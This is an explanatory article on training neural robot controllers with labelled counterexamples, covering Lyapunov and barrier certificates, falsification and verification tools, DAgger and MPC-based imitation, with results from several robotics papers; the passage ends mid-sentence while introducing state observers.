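# Training neural robot controllers for safety with labelled counterexamples and adversarial data

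## Neural controllers, counterexamples and labels

A controller is the part of a robot that computes its actions, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. Its input is the robot's state, such as the angle and speed of each joint, or raw sensor readings such as camera images. Control engineers traditionally derive the controller from a physical model of the robot. In many newer robots, the controller is a neural network, and training fits its thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) to data. Robotics papers often call such a controller a policy.

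Neural controllers can handle machines that resist hand-written control, but nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do in a state it did not encounter in training. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, describe this as a trade-off in which learning gives robots impressive performance but less transparency and no guarantee of safety. One response is to search for counterexamples, which are situations where the controller breaks a stated requirement, and train on them. A person or program labels each counterexample with the information that training needs, and the network is trained again with the new example in its data. Some engineers do this to obtain a controller that a computer can prove correct, and others to obtain one that fails less often. The two goals require different evidence.

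### The closed loop and its specification

The robot's state is x and its action is u. The dynamics f give the state one time step later, x′ = f(x, u). A controller π chooses each action from the current state, u = π(x), and the resulting state becomes its next input. This closed loop can be written as a single function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), that maps each state to the next. Safety is a property of g rather than of π alone, because a network that steers a light robot well may crash a heavy one. In continuous-time models, f gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state, so the closed loop is ẋ = f(x, π(x)).

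A specification is a precise statement of what the closed loop must always or never do, such as "from every starting state in this region, come to rest upright". Such statements can be written in formal languages with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Some of these languages give both a yes or no and a number for how far the behaviour is from the limit. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, gives the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.1 metres satisfies the rule by 0.15 metres, and closing at 0.3 metres breaks it by 0.05 metres. A training procedure can try to improve this margin.

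Two kinds of tool test a closed loop against its specification. A falsifier searches for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that the loop meets the specification. A verifier tries to prove that a region contains no counterexamples. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification is much easier in practice. A falsifier can stop at the first counterexample without searching exhaustively, and it makes few assumptions about the robot or the network. A verifier has to account for infinitely many states, including all those between any two test points, so it usually needs the dynamics in mathematical form.

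### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

"Comes to rest at the goal" is a claim about an endless future, and no computer can simulate every start for ever. A certificate replaces the claim with conditions on a single step. For stability the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. With x* as the goal state, it has to satisfy

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;

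V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

Each step reduces V by at least a fraction κ of its current value, so after n steps V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value. V therefore shrinks towards zero, a value it takes only at the goal. In continuous time the second condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x), which means that V must decrease along the robot's motion at a rate of at least κV(x).

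The argument has a gap if the robot can step out of the region where the condition holds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on proving such conditions by computer. They choose a box B around the goal and a level ρ, and define S as the states in B where V(x) < ρ. They then check, for every x in B, that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls as required and g(x) is still in B. Each state in S then moves to a state in B with a lower V, which is also in S. All of S therefore belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the robot reaches its goal. S is the certified region, and the true region of attraction may be larger.

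A barrier function h certifies safety. It is zero or positive on a set of states in which the controller can keep the robot, and negative on every unsafe state. In continuous time the condition is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some α > 0, wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does, so the robot can come up to the boundary but not cross it. The discrete-time version is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α at most 1. Dawson and colleagues use the opposite sign, with h ≤ 0 on the safe side, because it makes the connection to Lyapunov functions clearer. The states below any level of a Lyapunov function form a set that the robot never leaves, so every Lyapunov function supplies a family of barrier functions. A barrier function is not always a Lyapunov function, since a robot that never moves can be safe without ever reaching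 its goal.

For linear systems, textbook methods find a V directly. For most other systems, no general method scales, so researchers began to represent V and h as neural networks and train them, often together with the controller.

### A one-dimensional example

Take a robot whose state is one number, its signed distance x from the goal. Left alone it drifts away by 10% per step, and its motor can push back by at most 0.1:

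x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u, with |u| ≤ 1.

Suppose the specification requires the robot to reach x = 0 from every start with |x| ≤ 2, and the candidate certificate is V = x².

Suppose the controller is u = −0.5x. From the state 0.8 it applies −0.4 and the robot moves to 0.84. V rises from 0.64 to about 0.71, so 0.8 is a counterexample. Pushing harder fixes this. With u = −2x the controller outputs −1.6, which the motor limit clamps to −1, and the robot moves to 0.78. V falls to about 0.61.

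At x = 1.5, the motor's full force moves the robot to 1.65 − 0.1 = 1.55. No other action does better, so neither training nor a different certificate V can help. Under full force, x′ − 1 = 1.1(x − 1), so the distance from the point 1 grows by a tenth each step, and a robot that starts at 1.5 is outside the region after eight steps. Full force brings the robot closer to the goal only when 1.1x − 0.1 < x, that is, when x < 1. The region therefore has to shrink to |x| < 1.

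A counterexample, where V goes up when it should go down, can therefore mean either that the controller chose a bad action or that no allowed action can satisfy the condition. To tell which, one has to check whether the best available action satisfies it. This check is easier for barrier functions in the systems that Li and colleagues consider, where the action u enters the dynamics linearly and the allowed actions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The condition is then linear in u, so the best action is always at a corner of the polytope, and a computer need only try the corners.

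### Searching for violations and proving there are none

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual low-compute falsifier. Define the violation F(x) = V(g(x)) − V(x), which is positive wherever V rises. PGD starts from many points in the region, computes which small change of x would increase F fastest at each one, takes a step that way, and moves any point that has left the region back to its edge. (It is called "descent" because programmers usually state the task as lowering a safety margin.) PGD can miss violations, as in the example with the clamped controller u = −2x. From 0.9, F increases outwards, and three steps of size 0.04 carry the point past 1, into the states that violate the condition. From 0.3, F increases inwards, so the point moves to x = 0, where F is zero, and stays there without finding a violation. Large batches of starting points make such misses rarer but don't rule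 them out.

A certified bound is a limit on a function's output that provably holds for every input in a region. The verifier in the tutorial, alpha-beta-CROWN, computes one by enclosing each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For example, neural networks commonly use the function ReLU(y) = max(0, y). If y lies between −1 and 3, the line 0.75y + 0.75 is never below ReLU(y), and the line 0 is never above it. The program works backwards from the output, combining such lines through the controller, the dynamics and the certificate together, until it has one linear function that lies below the whole expression. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to compute. If that minimum is positive, the expression is positive everywhere in the box. If it is negative, the expression may still be positive, because the straight lines fit loosely. At y = 0, for example, the upper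 line gives 0.75, but ReLU(0) is 0.

Branch-and-bound tightens loose bounds by splitting the region into smaller boxes. Splitting the range of y at 0 removes the error in bounding ReLU, which is exactly 0 on one piece and y on the other. The procedure discards each box where the bound settles the question, cuts the others in two, and repeats until no boxes remain. It can cut a box along its longest side, but it usually helps more to cut the side with the largest product of length and slope in the linear bound. Graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes can still grow very quickly as the state gains dimensions.

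Li and colleagues run the tools that need the least computation first. They start with PGD, then compute bounds in a single pass, then use branch-and-bound with further searches for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes. The program returns "verified", "falsified" or, if it reaches the time limit, "unknown". Older verifiers pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver for logical or integer constraints. Dawson and colleagues describe one such method that its developers had demonstrated only on networks of 16 neurons.

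### The counterexample-guided loop

The training loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let a programmer write a program with holes in it, together with a plain reference version that defines the right behaviour. The computer then had to find constants c for the holes such that the completed program S agreed with the reference P on every input x:

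there exists c such that, for all x, P(x) = S(x, c).

Testing each candidate on every input is impractical when there are 2³² or more inputs. The procedure starts with one random input. One solver finds constants that work for the inputs collected so far, and a second solver looks for an input on which those constants fail. If it finds one, that input joins the collection and the first solver tries again. If it can show that there is none, the program is finished. If the first solver can show that no constants fit the collection, the sketch itself is wrong, just as a specification is wrong if it requires the robot to return from x = 1.5.

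The method depends on an empirical hypothesis stated in *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012): for most problems, a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases, so any program that handles those inputs handles every input. For one part of the AES encryption cipher, the procedure found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after only 600 candidates. In the 2006 experiments, the number of rounds roughly followed the number of unknown bits rather than the size of the input space. If this pattern carries over to neural controllers, which is not guaranteed, training may need more rounds for networks with many weights but not necessarily for robots with large state spaces.

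Applied to a neural controller, the loop runs like this:

1. Train the controller, and the certificate if there is one, on the current data.
2. Run a falsifier over the region.
3. If it finds counterexamples, label them, add them to the data and go back to step 1.
4. If it finds none, call the verifier. A proof ends the loop. A counterexample from the verifier goes to step 3. The answer "unknown" leaves the engineer to allow more time, shrink the region or change the network.

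Projects without a verifier stop when the falsifier finds no counterexamples or the money runs out. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses both a falsifier and a verifier. Its controller and Lyapunov function are networks with one hidden layer of 80 neurons each. In each round, PGD searches for violations for 60 steps, the solver dReal then attempts the proof, and violations found by either go into the training data. In the paper's numerical test, dReal eventually confirmed the conditions over the whole region it had to check.

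The loop loses some of its guarantees when it adjusts network weights instead of program constants. Solar-Lezama's solver returns only candidates that are right on every past counterexample. Gradient training only lowers an average error, so a network can learn to handle a new counterexample and start failing on an earlier one. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, identify this as a basic difference between formal synthesis, which seeks an exact fit to examples whose labels are assumed correct, and machine learning, which tolerates noisy labels and some mistakes. They also note that the loop may not terminate when the set of candidates is infinite, as the set of possible weights is in principle. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), argue from learning theory that their version terminates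 with high probability, but they assume that the property is realizable, meaning that some function satisfies it.

That assumption matters because gradient training cannot show that a task is impossible. At x = 1.5 in the example, every gain above two-thirds reaches the motor limit and produces the same violation of about 0.15. The gradient with respect to the gain is therefore zero, and the error stops changing. An engineer watching the training would see the same flat line if the network were too small for its task or the certificate were badly chosen. Li and colleagues add that, in practice, the loop often needs a specially designed starting point, and the resulting network may be hard to verify even when it behaves well.

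### Where labels come from and what they cost

A counterexample is no use for training until it carries a label, which may be the size of the violation, a safe or unsafe mark, or the correct action. The cheapest source is a formula that a computer evaluates. For a Lyapunov condition, training can minimise the average violation over N sampled states,

L = (1/N) Σ max(0, V(g(xⱼ)) − (1 − κ)V(xⱼ)).

Nobody has to know the right action for this training. In the example with κ set to 0, a gain of 0.5 gives a violation of 0.066 at the state 0.8. A gain of 0.6 would reduce the violation to 0.052, so the gradient update increases the gain. Dawson and colleagues train a certificate this way for a pendulum on 10,000 random states, and one for a satellite that must keep its distance from another on 100,000, with no human labelling. The human effort goes into writing the dynamics and the requirement as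 mathematics beforehand.

A formula can also produce a corrected output. Zavatteri and colleagues give the example of a toy network that returns 10 for the input −3, although the property requires an output of 0 or less for every input of 0 or less. Using only computing time, their program finds the smallest change that satisfies the property and adds the pair (−3, 0) to the data, along with other valid pairs sampled nearby. They choose the smallest change to disturb the rest of the network's behaviour as little as possible. This matters in their real test case, a robot in a room with people and animals, because the network learns from crowd workers' ratings of how appropriate each action would be, which were collected at some expense. The dataset has 11,050 examples, of which 8,840 are used for training.

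A simulator can label states whose consequences take many steps to appear. It simulates the robot from each state and records whether the robot falls, crashes or reaches its goal. Dawson and colleagues recount that Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause used simulation this way in 2018 to decide which states near the edge of an estimated region of attraction belonged inside it. Each label requires a full run and is only as accurate as the simulator's physics.

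An expert controller supplies the action that the network should have taken. The expert is often a program that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, which works well but may be too slow for the robot's computer. For a small ground vehicle, Dawson and colleagues recorded such a planner on 100 random ten-second trajectories, sampled ten times a second, and trained a small network on the resulting 10,000 labelled states. Each label requires solving one optimisation problem, and an expert must already exist. The expert must also be able to succeed. At x = 1.5, even a perfect expert would apply full force and fail, and so would a network that copied it perfectly.

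People are the most expensive source of labels. They may compare two recordings, draw a curve of progress along a video, or take over the controls when things go wrong. A takeover is unusually informative because it marks the moment as bad and supplies the correct action. Wan and colleagues rate human judgement as costly, sparse and sometimes subjective or inconsistent, but closer to the task's actual aim than any substitute. Across the kinds of judge they survey, they find that credibility falls as verdicts become easier to obtain and more frequent. Formulas fit this pattern only partly. They take little computation to evaluate and can provide real guarantees, but only where the state estimates and the assumed physics are right, and there may be no formula for "put the cup down gently".

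### Measuring verifiability

Verifiability is how far such training has made a controller provable. Its measures are whether the proof succeeds, how long it takes, and how large a region it covers. None of these is very informative alone. A proof for a tiny region around the goal is easy to get, and times are comparable only for the same verifier, hardware and region. Li and colleagues made such a comparison and found that a simulated quadrotor controller trained on certified bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Region size can also be a training goal. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller to enlarge the certified volume, then runs alpha-beta-CROWN separately to find the largest level that it can prove.

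The certified region also depends on the certificate's conditions. In the one-dimensional example, every starting point with |x| < 1 reaches the goal under the clamped controller, but if the condition requires V to decrease by at least 1% per step, the proof covers only |x| up to about 0.95.

A lower failure rate in tests is a different kind of result, because it describes only the tests that were run. Suppose an engineer claims that V falls at every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 1.001, but the claim is false on two slivers that together make up a thousandth of the region. A thousand random test states will miss both slivers more than one time in three. Dawson and colleagues warn that even zero error on all the training points is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid. Conversely, a verifier may be unable to prove that a controller is correct even when it is correct everywhere,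 because the bounds on the controller are too loose to give an answer in the time allowed. Training that removes failures may not tighten those bounds.

A proof applies to the model f, not to the physical robot. Delays, errors in the estimated state and forces missing from the model can make a certified controller fail on real hardware, unless the proof accounts for them. For a robot that acts on camera images, even building the model is hard, because there is rarely a reliable formula for predicting the next image.

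## Vehicles and a flying robot trained on an expert's corrections

A network can learn to control a robot by copying an expert, which may be a person or a planning program too slow to run on the robot's computer. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the expert and trains the network to output the expert's action in each recorded state. The network has no data on the states that the expert avoids. A driver who keeps to the middle of the lane never shows how to come back from the edge, and a network that copies this driver with small errors may well drift to the edge.

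### Drift and the DAgger algorithm

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how much this drift can cost. Suppose each step of a run costs between 0 and 1, and the network disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the network's total cost J can then be as high as

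J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T appears because the first mistake can come at any step, and the other because that mistake can spoil every later step. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be 0.1.

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The expert drives first, and the network trains on that data. Then the network drives, and the expert labels each state the network reached with the action the expert would have taken. These pairs join the earlier data, the network trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. If the network's error rate on the states it visits is ε, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get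 back on course within a few steps, u is small. If one mistake ruins the run whatever the expert does, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person labelled each image with the correct steering, at about 1,000 images per lap. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller got stuck whenever it ended up right against one.

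Continuous actions can make drift worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in continuous control can grow exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. For the one-dimensional robot of the previous section, for example, an uncorrected displacement is 2.6 times as large after ten steps. The remedy therefore has to change the data or the way the robot executes its actions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger, which changes the data, as a standard method.

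### Labelling only the runs that fail

DAgger asks the expert to label every state the learner visits, including those it already handles well. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, asked the expert only about runs that broke a specification. They simulated a car and a quadrotor, each of which had to follow a path defined by waypoints. Starting from anywhere in a given region, the vehicle had to stay inside a tube of radius ρ around the path until it reached a target region.

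The expert is a model-predictive controller (MPC), a planner of the kind described in the previous section. It finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions for the next several steps, applies only the first, and then plans again. The cost is the distance to a waypoint some way ahead plus a penalty on control effort. The MPC has no information about the tube and does not account for disturbances. Clavière and colleagues tuned its cost by trial and error until the vehicle stayed inside the tube in practice.

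The falsifier simulates the vehicle from a random start. If the run is safe, the program finds the step j at which the vehicle came closest to breaking the specification, and the direction Δx that would take it over the limit. It then works out how to move the start so that the state at step j shifts in that direction. This requires the matrix Kⱼ of derivatives of the state at step j with respect to the start, which the chain rule builds up one step at a time:

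K₀ = I, Kⱼ₊₁ = (I + τ(∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x)) Kⱼ,

where τ is the length of a time step, I the identity matrix, and ∂π/∂x the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. The start moves a short way along KⱼᵀΔx, and the program simulates again. After a fixed number of such moves, or once it finds a violation, it begins from a new random start. Vehicles that stay in the tube but never arrive are harder to catch, because no single moment proves the failure. The specification therefore also forbids velocities that point away from the next waypoint.

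The MPC computes its own action at the states in each failing run. The program keeps a state only if that action differs enough from the network's. It adds a fixed number of these examples to all the earlier ones, to keep the network from unlearning what it already did correctly.

| | Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 12 |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 3, with 3 to 10 neurons each | 1 to 4, with 10 to 20 neurons each |
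| Labelled states at the start | 200 | 100 |
| Labelled states added per round | 100 | 50 |
| Tasks completed within 25 rounds | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Rounds needed when successful | 1 to 21 | 1 to 5 |

These datasets are small, since even the car that needed 21 rounds would have trained on only about 2,200 labelled states. Clavière and colleagues do not report the number of expert queries, which was higher because the MPC also had to compute the actions that were too similar to keep.

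All five car networks that failed had only three or four neurons in their first hidden layer. Four other networks this narrow succeeded, as did all 16 with wider first layers. A car's state has four variables, and three neurons can pass on only three combinations of them, so more counterexamples may not have helped. Clavière and colleagues picked the network shapes at random and did not try several on the same task, so the link between layer width and failure is only suggestive. The one quadrotor failure was on the path with by far the sharpest bend.

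"Completed" means that the falsifier found no violation within its budget. Clavière and colleagues proved nothing about the final networks and left formal verification to future work. Their comparison of search methods shows that a falsifier can miss failures. They took 13 car networks and 10 quadrotor networks from various stages of training and gave each method 250 simulations per network. The gradient search found failures in 12 of the car networks and all 10 quadrotor networks. Random starts found failures in only five car networks and no quadrotor networks, but one of those five was the car network that had passed the gradient search. A network like that would have counted as a success if training had stopped there.

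### Coverage of the flying robot's states

A falsifier can return many nearly identical failures, and having the expert label all of them is wasteful. *Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dang, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid to spread the labels out. The flying robot has two thrusters and moves in a two-dimensional plane. Its six state variables are two coordinates, an angle and their rates of change. The expert is again an MPC, which brings the robot to rest at the origin.

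They also drop the requirement to stay close to a reference path, since a network may fly differently from the expert and still do the job, or even do it better. Their specification, in signal temporal logic (one of the formal languages introduced earlier), reads as follows, with ‖x‖ as the length of the state vector:

always ‖x‖ ≤ 15, and always (if ‖x‖ ≥ 2, then within 14 seconds ‖x‖ falls below 2 and stays there).

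To measure coverage, Dang and colleagues divide the range of possible states into equal cells with sides of 2ε, so every state lies within ε of its cell's centre along each axis. The training data may contain at most one sample per cell. They use a second, finer grid to measure how much they have tested, by calculating the share of its cells that the training samples or the falsifier's runs have entered.

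The program uses the grid to choose which failing states to pass to the expert. When the falsifier returns failing runs, the program discards every state in a cell that already holds training data. It gives priority to the remaining states in cells next to those already covered, so that the region the network has learned grows outwards instead of forming isolated patches. The MPC then flies the robot from each selected state, and the program adds samples from the whole flight to the training data, again at most one per cell. The network therefore trains on complete recoveries, whereas in DAgger it trains only on what the expert would have done at each point of a bad run.

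Training can stop while the controller is still failing if every new counterexample falls in a cell that is already covered. The program then has nothing to add and reports that the grid is probably too coarse. A finer grid helps, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Eight divisions per axis give 64 cells in two dimensions and 262,144 in the flying robot's six. Dang and colleagues give no coverage figure for this robot, and even full coverage would not prove the controller safe.

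Dang and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons for six rounds, which took about two hours on a desktop computer. To compare it with the MPC, they varied the limits in the specification and estimated the size of the set of limits that each controller failed to meet. The network's set was 2.12 times as large as the MPC's after the first round, 1.52 times after the second and 1.25 times after the fifth. By the second round the network overshot less, but it still could not hold the robot as close to the origin as the MPC did. They attributed this to the robot's instability there. The grid may also contribute, because one sample per cell leaves little data near the origin, where small errors matter most.

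Falsification can also guide training without an expert. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) finds scenarios in which a ship's controller breaks temporal-logic rules and adds them to the controller's training set. The controller learns from rewards instead of corrected actions.

### Relabelling actions that the robot did not take

In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a safety filter as the expert. The filter monitors a controller and replaces commands that would lead to failure. In simulation, it is given the exact positions of a wheeled robot, the walls and a walking person, and it searches for the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies a barrier condition for each obstacle. A student network learns to make the same corrections from three recent camera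 frames, the robot's speed and the proposed command.

Yoo and colleagues recorded 4,800 simulated episodes in each of three places, half with the filter in control and half without, using three navigation controllers. Dangerous commands are rare in such recordings, so the team added more by replacing the command at each recorded moment with random alternatives and having the teacher correct those too. They drew extra alternatives where a safety limit divided the range of possible commands. The camera frames stay valid because they depend on where the robot is, not on its next command. This increased the number of examples per place from 1.5 million to 12 million without further simulation.

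The extra labels helped only when the training data came from all three navigation controllers. In that case they raised the share of collision-free simulated runs from 83.9% to 86.1%, but for students trained on data from a single controller they lowered it from 83.6% to 81.6%. The teacher reached 91.5%, and robots without a filter reached 53.0%. The labels cover new commands at old states, so they show the student where the limit between safe and unsafe commands lies but add no new situations. The procedure also doesn't search for the student's failures, and it lacks DAgger's remedy for drift because the student never drives while the team collects data.

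The team then tested the filter on a real robot in 180 episodes, with people who were not in the training data. The robot avoided collisions in 39 of 90 episodes without the filter and in 71 of 90 with it. A barrier condition can support a proof of safety when the state is known exactly, but this training does not transfer such a proof to the student.

### When the expert is wrong, slow or better informed

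A student copies its teacher's mistakes. Yoo and colleagues' teacher keeps an extra margin in case a person changes speed or direction. When they removed the margin, the teacher hit people in 12.1% of runs, up from 7.3%, and a student trained on its labels hit people in 15.3%, up from 10.8%. Clavière's MPC carries a similar risk because its cost function does not include the tube. If the MPC itself would leave the tube from some state, its label for that state does not correct the failure.

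Labels can also contradict each other when each is reasonable on its own. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate an MPC that swings up a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The MPC solves a problem with several locally best answers, so it may push left in one state and right in an almost identical one. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average, which may be hardly any push. They therefore give less weight to an example if the MPC takes longer to reach the goal from it than from neighbouring states. This lowered the failure rate, although it cannot choose between two equally fast answers. Out of 1,000 random starts, the network succeeded where the MPC failed in 4.2%, and the MPC succeeded where the network failed in 4.3%.

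The usual reason for copying an MPC is that it is slow, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes. De Baecke's MPC needed up to 0.73 seconds to choose an action, while the network took less than a thousandth of a second on a graphics processor. During training, though, the slow expert still has to supply every label. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) avoids this by using the expert's sensitivity to small changes in the state to create 100 to 200 extra examples for each time step of one demonstration. Human experts find it hard to give good corrections when control constantly switches between them and the network, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out.

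If an expert sees more than the learner does, the learner may be unable to follow the expert's labels. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which the player must reach one of four corners. The expert is told which corner and goes straight there. The learner is not told, so the same observation comes with four different correct actions. The learner needs to visit the corners in turn, which the expert never does. DAgger does not solve the problem because it only collects more labels from the same expert. In three simulated tasks that the experts always completed, learners trained with DAgger succeeded in 38%, 15% and 84% of runs. Learners given the same observations as the experts matched or came close to the experts' performance.

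The remedy is to restrict the teacher to information that the student's observations also contain. Mammadov and colleagues trained their teacher this way, which raised the students' success to between 98% and 100%. Yoo and colleagues' teacher ignores any person who does not appear in the student's three frames. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) applies the same rule to a walking robot's teacher, even though this makes the teacher weaker. Teachers with extra information remain popular because they save training time. In controlled comparisons in *To Distill or Decide* (2025), copying such a teacher converged faster than reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward.

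### Results for equal numbers of labels

Neither Clavière and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues trained a second network on the same number of randomly chosen states for comparison. Their controllers improved with more counterexamples, but might also have improved with any other data from the expert.

The closest test of this used a robot arm that pushes clutter aside to reach an object. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 26,373 labels from the same teacher and tested them in 511 simulated scenes. The arm succeeded in 66.7% of scenes when the labelled states came from the teacher's own runs, and in 87.8% when they were states the learner had reached. Increasing the labels from the teacher's runs to 111,555 raised success to only 78.8%, so the choice of states mattered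 more than a fourfold increase in labels. But the learner's states came from good runs as well as bad ones, so this result supports DAgger rather than counterexamples in particular.

De Baecke and colleagues come closer to testing a search for failures. Their network also predicts how long the pendulum will take to reach its goal. On a good run, this prediction falls by one time step at every step. When the prediction stalls or jumps, the network has probably made a mistake, and the program sends states from just before that point to the expert. In simulation, this method performed as well as DAgger, which sampled the visited states uniformly, but used less than half the training data and about a third of the training time.

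No such comparison exists for states found by a falsifier. Clavière's search results suggest that the advantage could be large for the quadrotor, because 250 random flights contained no failure for any of the ten networks, so the expert would have had no failing run to correct. The random flights could still have supplied useful labels wherever the network and the MPC disagreed, but nobody has measured how much those labels would have helped.

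## Pendulum and quadrotor controllers trained on violations of a stability condition

Training a controller on the Lyapunov condition needs no expert, because the formula for violating the condition supplies the labels. Training adjusts the controller and its certificate V together until the violations disappear, and a verifier then checks the result over a whole region. The pendulums and quadrotors in this work were all simulated.

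### An exact solver in the training loop

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a linear controller together with a neural Lyapunov function. Their training minimises the average, over sampled states, of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x))) + V(0)²,

with the goal at x = 0. The first term is positive where V is negative, the second where V rises along the robot's motion, and the third unless V is zero at the goal. When training settles, the solver dReal searches for a state outside a small ball around the goal where V is not positive or does not fall. Any state it finds joins the training data, and training resumes.

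If dReal reports that no such state exists, this is proven. If it returns a state, that state may be a false alarm, because it may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the search condition. False alarms do no harm, because dReal supplies only the state's coordinates, and the training formula gives the state a violation of zero if nothing is wrong there. A mistaken expert would have supplied a wrong action.

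Gradient descent rarely finds a good controller from a random start, so Chang and colleagues started from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard controller for a linear approximation of the robot. For the pendulum, they proved that the conditions hold at every state within a distance of 6 from upright. Across their examples, they report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than LQR's.

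The exact solver took about 2% as long as the learning for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and 8% as long for a two-link robot with four. More complicated expressions are harder to solve because the solver has to handle the controller, the dynamics and the certificate nested inside one another. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai et al., 2021) uses neural networks for both the controller and the certificate, along with mixed-integer programming, in which whole-number variables record whether each ReLU is on or off. This method handles more state variables, but it requires a piecewise linear approximation of the robot's dynamics.

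### Where the condition has to hold

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, removed the exact solver from the training loop and changed the stability condition. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box B around the goal. They then certified the largest level set of V (all the states with V below some number) that fits inside B. This can make the certified region too small and the training task impossible.

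Their example of the first problem is a robot that moves in a plane according to x′ = x + 0.1u. The controller is u = −x, the certificate is V = x₁² + x₂², and B is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the position by 0.9 and V by 0.81, which satisfies the decrease condition with κ = 0.1. The robot heads straight for the centre from anywhere in the square, so the whole square belongs to the region of attraction. But the largest level set that fits inside the square is the circle of radius 1, so the older recipe certifies 79% of the square and leaves out the corners. For the same robot in six dimensions, it would certify only 8% of the box.

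The one-dimensional robot x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u shows what happens when V cannot fall everywhere in B, unlike the previous example, where V falls on the whole square. If B is |x| ≤ 2, the older condition requires V to fall at x = 1.5, where no allowed action can make it fall. A training loop would keep collecting counterexamples there, however good the controller was near the goal. The weaker condition that Yang and colleagues introduced, and that the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial later adopted, applies only where V(x) is below a level ρ. With V = x², κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, the clamped controller u = −2x satisfies this condition on the same box.

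The results for their simulated quadrotors were similar. Under the older condition, PGD could always find new violations during training, so attempting a proof was pointless. Under the new condition, PGD soon stopped finding violations for the quadrotor with lidar. Yang and colleagues explain that the older condition can be satisfied only if all of B lies inside the region that V can certify, which is unlikely for a large box with six or more dimensions. Many of the counterexamples therefore came from a problem with the condition itself, which training on them could not fix.

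### The controller, the observer and the certificate

Yang and colleagues build some of the requirements into the networks, so that training does not have to learn them. The controller is

π(x) = clamp(N(x) − N(x*) + u*),

where N is a neural network, x* the goal state, u* the action that holds the robot there, and "clamp" cuts the result off at the motor limits. At x = x* the two network terms cancel, so the controller outputs exactly u*.

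The certificate is either a quadratic function or a network with an extra term,

V(x) = |M(x) − M(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where M is a network, R a matrix that training adjusts, ε a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. The second term is positive everywhere except at the goal, whatever values R takes. V is therefore zero at the goal and positive elsewhere from the start, and only the decrease condition is left to train.

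Some robots cannot measure their full state. One of the pendulums has a sensor for its angle but not its speed, and one of the quadrotors has only a lidar that measures distances along six rays. These robots need an observer, which keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and corrects it after each reading y:

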